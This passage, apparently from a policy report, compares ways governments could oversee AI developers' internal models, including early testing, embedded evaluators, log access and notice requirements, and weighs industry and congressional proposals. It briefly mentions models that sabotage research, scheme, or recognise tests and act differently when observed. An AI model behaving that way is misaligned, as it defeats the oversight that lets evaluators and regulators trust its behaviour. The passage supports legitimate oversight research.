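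METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on further evidence that included its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without that evidence. Some of that evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model and many people had used it. A reviewer of a model that was never released would have no such record, so the company's own evidence would need to be much better.

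There is no public sign that any government received more from the pilot or the review than ordinary readers did. METR wrote private reports for the participating companies and then a public one. METR is also partnering with AISI, belongs to a consortium run by NIST and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. These connections could help officials understand the findings, but they aren't evidence that METR passed on any company's confidential information.

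### Five ways to see more

Governments could learn more about internal models by testing them when internal use begins, assessing whole companies periodically, placing evaluators inside developers, requiring access to logs, or requiring notice when staff start using a model. The table shows estimates of how much of each kind of commitment these options could check, assuming the developer cooperates and the outsiders can report what they find.

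| Option | Assessing capability | Safeguards during development | Monitoring | Security of weights | Limits on internal use | Reporting and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test when internal use begins | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Periodic company-level assessment | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
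| Access to logs | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Notice when internal use begins | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

#### Testing when internal use begins

An earlier test would fix the problem of late access but would still examine only the model. Before staff give the model real work, the test could show officials whether it is above a capability threshold or tends to sabotage research. The developer could also supply its monitoring software for testing.

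One test at the start may not be enough, because staff can keep changing the model. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, and again when a system is given new tools or fine-tuned further.

The main drawbacks are the demand on testers' time and the delay. If five developers each introduced six new models or substantial variants a year, and each test took 15 working days, testing would take 450 working days a year, enough to keep almost two teams busy full time. If staff had to wait for the results, each developer would lose 90 working days of use a year, spread over its six models.

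#### Periodic company-level assessment

An assessor who looks at the whole company can examine its monitoring, its permissions and several models together. METR considers this much more promising for assessing risks from misaligned models than studying one model at the point of release. A company-wide assessment also doesn't have to delay any model, though the company's staff have to spend time answering questions and agreeing on what the assessor may publish.

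A periodic assessment can miss a model that is trained and deactivated between visits. METR's pilot period ended in March 2026, and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late in the year. OpenAI began training Internal Model 1 in May or June and deactivated it after the July break-in. More frequent visits would shorten the gaps between them but cost more, and a company that knew the dates could delay risky work until the assessors had left.

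#### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models being trained, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak to staff. They could therefore check promises that testing a model can't verify, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Checking the security of the weights would take specialists, since model evaluators may not know how to test a data centre's defences.

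Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and SecureBio and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

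Embedding is expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan, according to Transformer.

Because Anthropic pays Accenture, Accenture could be reluctant to report harsh findings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Unless their contracts or the law let them report to a government, officials may learn no more than the public does.

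#### Access to logs

Logs are the best evidence of whether a developer has kept a promise about its conduct, such as a promise to pause a training job. They provide little evidence of what the model could do if asked, so they can't replace testing.

The EU's information requests and Illinois's audits are steps toward giving outsiders sight of internal models. An agency with a general right to logs would have to handle huge amounts of data, much of it commercially sensitive or about individual employees. It probably wouldn't have the resources to repeat a company's own monitoring and would have to check samples.

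#### Notice when internal use begins

Stix and colleagues recommended that developers write a system card before they deploy a model internally and share the card with relevant government agencies. The card would describe the model's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. A simpler notice could contain only the model's name, the date and the number of staff with access.

A notice provides the missing date, though it doesn't prove that a company kept any promise. Officials could ask whether the capability assessment came before that date and measure how long the company took to publish a risk analysis. They would also know which models to request for testing, including those the company never intends to release.

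Requiring notice when internal use of a model begins is the cheapest of the five options, and it would make the other four work better. The difficulty is defining when that use begins. A rule could require notice at a formal step, such as OpenAI's safety review before ordinary staff use. But Internal Model 1 had only a few users, all doing research, so this rule might have missed it. A second trigger, based on computing power or the number of agents running at once, could catch such cases.

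### Who is proposing what

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo argues that testing the final snapshot of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this proposal, because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and OpenAI has since chosen it as one. But METR's pilot supports the point about procedures, since much of what METR learned about monitoring came from information that only the companies had.

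Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo, made a broader set of five recommendations. They wanted companies to share information with governments, test for scheming before internal use, and set rules on which staff may use which systems. They also proposed two internal oversight bodies and joint emergency plans with governments.

#### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier of AI (Amodei, 2026). He suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government authority to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for not relying on promises: "The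 only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

The wait would affect internal use more than any existing commitment does. If it had applied to Mythos Preview from the first day of staff use, 24 February, Anthropic could not have used the model to develop its successor before 25 April, 18 days after the model's limited release on 7 April. Even a government test in the last month before release would have finished before the model could help to build the next one.

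The wait would be less useful against other risks because, as described, it restricts only the use of a model to develop its successor. Staff might still give the model other work from the first day. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei's plan includes, could check whether the company complied with the wait.

The legislative framework Anthropic published in June addresses companies choosing lenient evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer and create a system for rating and assigning evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, although the rating and assignment system does not exist yet.

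On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. Applying this to internal models would require outsiders to know a model's abilities before its release.

An earlier OpenAI proposal included outside evaluation but did not let the evaluator block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's June framework, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail testing. For that power to affect internal models, the law would have to define deployment to include internal use. The paper also warns that most of what OpenAI's proposal needs to work has yet to be built, much of it by policymakers.

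#### Congress and the White House

The bills in Congress would mostly strengthen the testers. In July, Transformer reported that a House committee had considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's current role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more powers. The Great American AI Act, a draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

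Transformer mentions no provision in either that would require notice of internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further on access, but its main penalty is for external deployment.

None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote on 30 November that federal legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may be more willing to act, but any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced, and the White House may resist it.

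The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. The accord six companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as telling companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

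#### Critics of new rules

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term usually means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example with rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

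The charge has some merit, because large companies can bear audits and waiting periods more easily than small ones. Legislators could address part of it by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as the state laws do. If the concern is that Anthropic would have too much influence over its own regulation, assigning evaluators independently would reduce that influence.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had suggested product liability as an alternative to an approval regime. Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful without requiring the government to understand every model. But it is less suited to internal use, because a model that nobody has bought may not count as a product, and an outsider may not know that an internal model caused the harm. Hugging Face, for example, announced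 its break-in without knowing who was responsible. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic.

### Objections to wider access

#### Leaks and theft

Every additional person with access gives thieves another target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after an evaluation ends. It proposes that companies set time limits and grant only the access each task requires, since someone who only sends questions to a model poses different risks from someone who can read its weights. The paper covers private evaluators, not government agencies, and Google supported it.

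Working on a company's premises with its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, should reduce the risk further. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for evaluators who work remotely. AISI's July incident shows that testers need good controls too.

#### Trade secrets

A developer may worry that its training methods will reach competitors, especially if one evaluator works for several companies. Apollo Research proposes that an independent assessor review the sensitive details of a training run and report only the conclusion. This protects the developer, but everyone else has to trust the assessor. If readers had seen only an assessor's conclusion about Anthropic's February report, they would not have learned about the survey of 16 people or the miscounted answer. Giving a government agency a fuller, confidential version would be a reasonable compromise.

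Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement should protect the secrets of both developers and evaluators. Evaluators need to keep some test questions hidden, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them.

#### Delay

Only some of the options slow a company down. Giving notice takes very little time, and embedded evaluators can work while development continues. Mandatory waits and testing before internal use cause delay. A 15-day test would have taken up more than a third of Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use before release. A government could make the delay less disruptive by letting a small group use the model in isolation during the test.

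A country that slows its own companies may help its rivals. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still thinks some delay is justified, and he pairs his plan with export controls and talks with China.

#### Scarce government expertise

Governments may not have enough skilled people to use the access they get. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but even AISI might struggle to follow several companies' internal models all year. Private evaluators could do much of the work, with public officials setting standards and checking a sample of it. But they recruit from the same small pool of experts as governments, and $1 billion budgets will make it harder for agencies to compete. Notice requirements take the least expertise, so governments could start with them while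 they hire.

#### Misuse of access by the state

An agency that can inspect every internal model might use what it learns for spying, cyber-attacks or political pressure. The NSA is already a customer as well as a tester. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. A developer could reasonably fear that similar hostility would affect how officials treat its confidential information.

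Giving CAISI a basis in law would help protect it from such pressure. The law could also limit how officials use the information, or reserve detailed access for independent evaluators and send the government only dates, conclusions and reports of serious breaches. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* tries to strike this balance. It would let the government block dangerous deployments, but it warns against overly broad regulatory power. But secrecy also carries a political risk, because it leaves a few people inside a company in sole control of the most powerful systems.

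#### Tests of early models that mislead

An early version of a model may be less capable than the finished one, so a good test result can be falsely reassuring. It may also behave worse, so a bad result could cause alarm about a problem that later training will fix. This is a sound reason to test late for decisions about release, but if staff are using the early version, it is the right one to test for decisions about internal use. Testers would need to record which version they examined and repeat the test after substantial changes.

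Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. Apollo Research argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Records of real use would also help, because they show how the model behaved outside tests.
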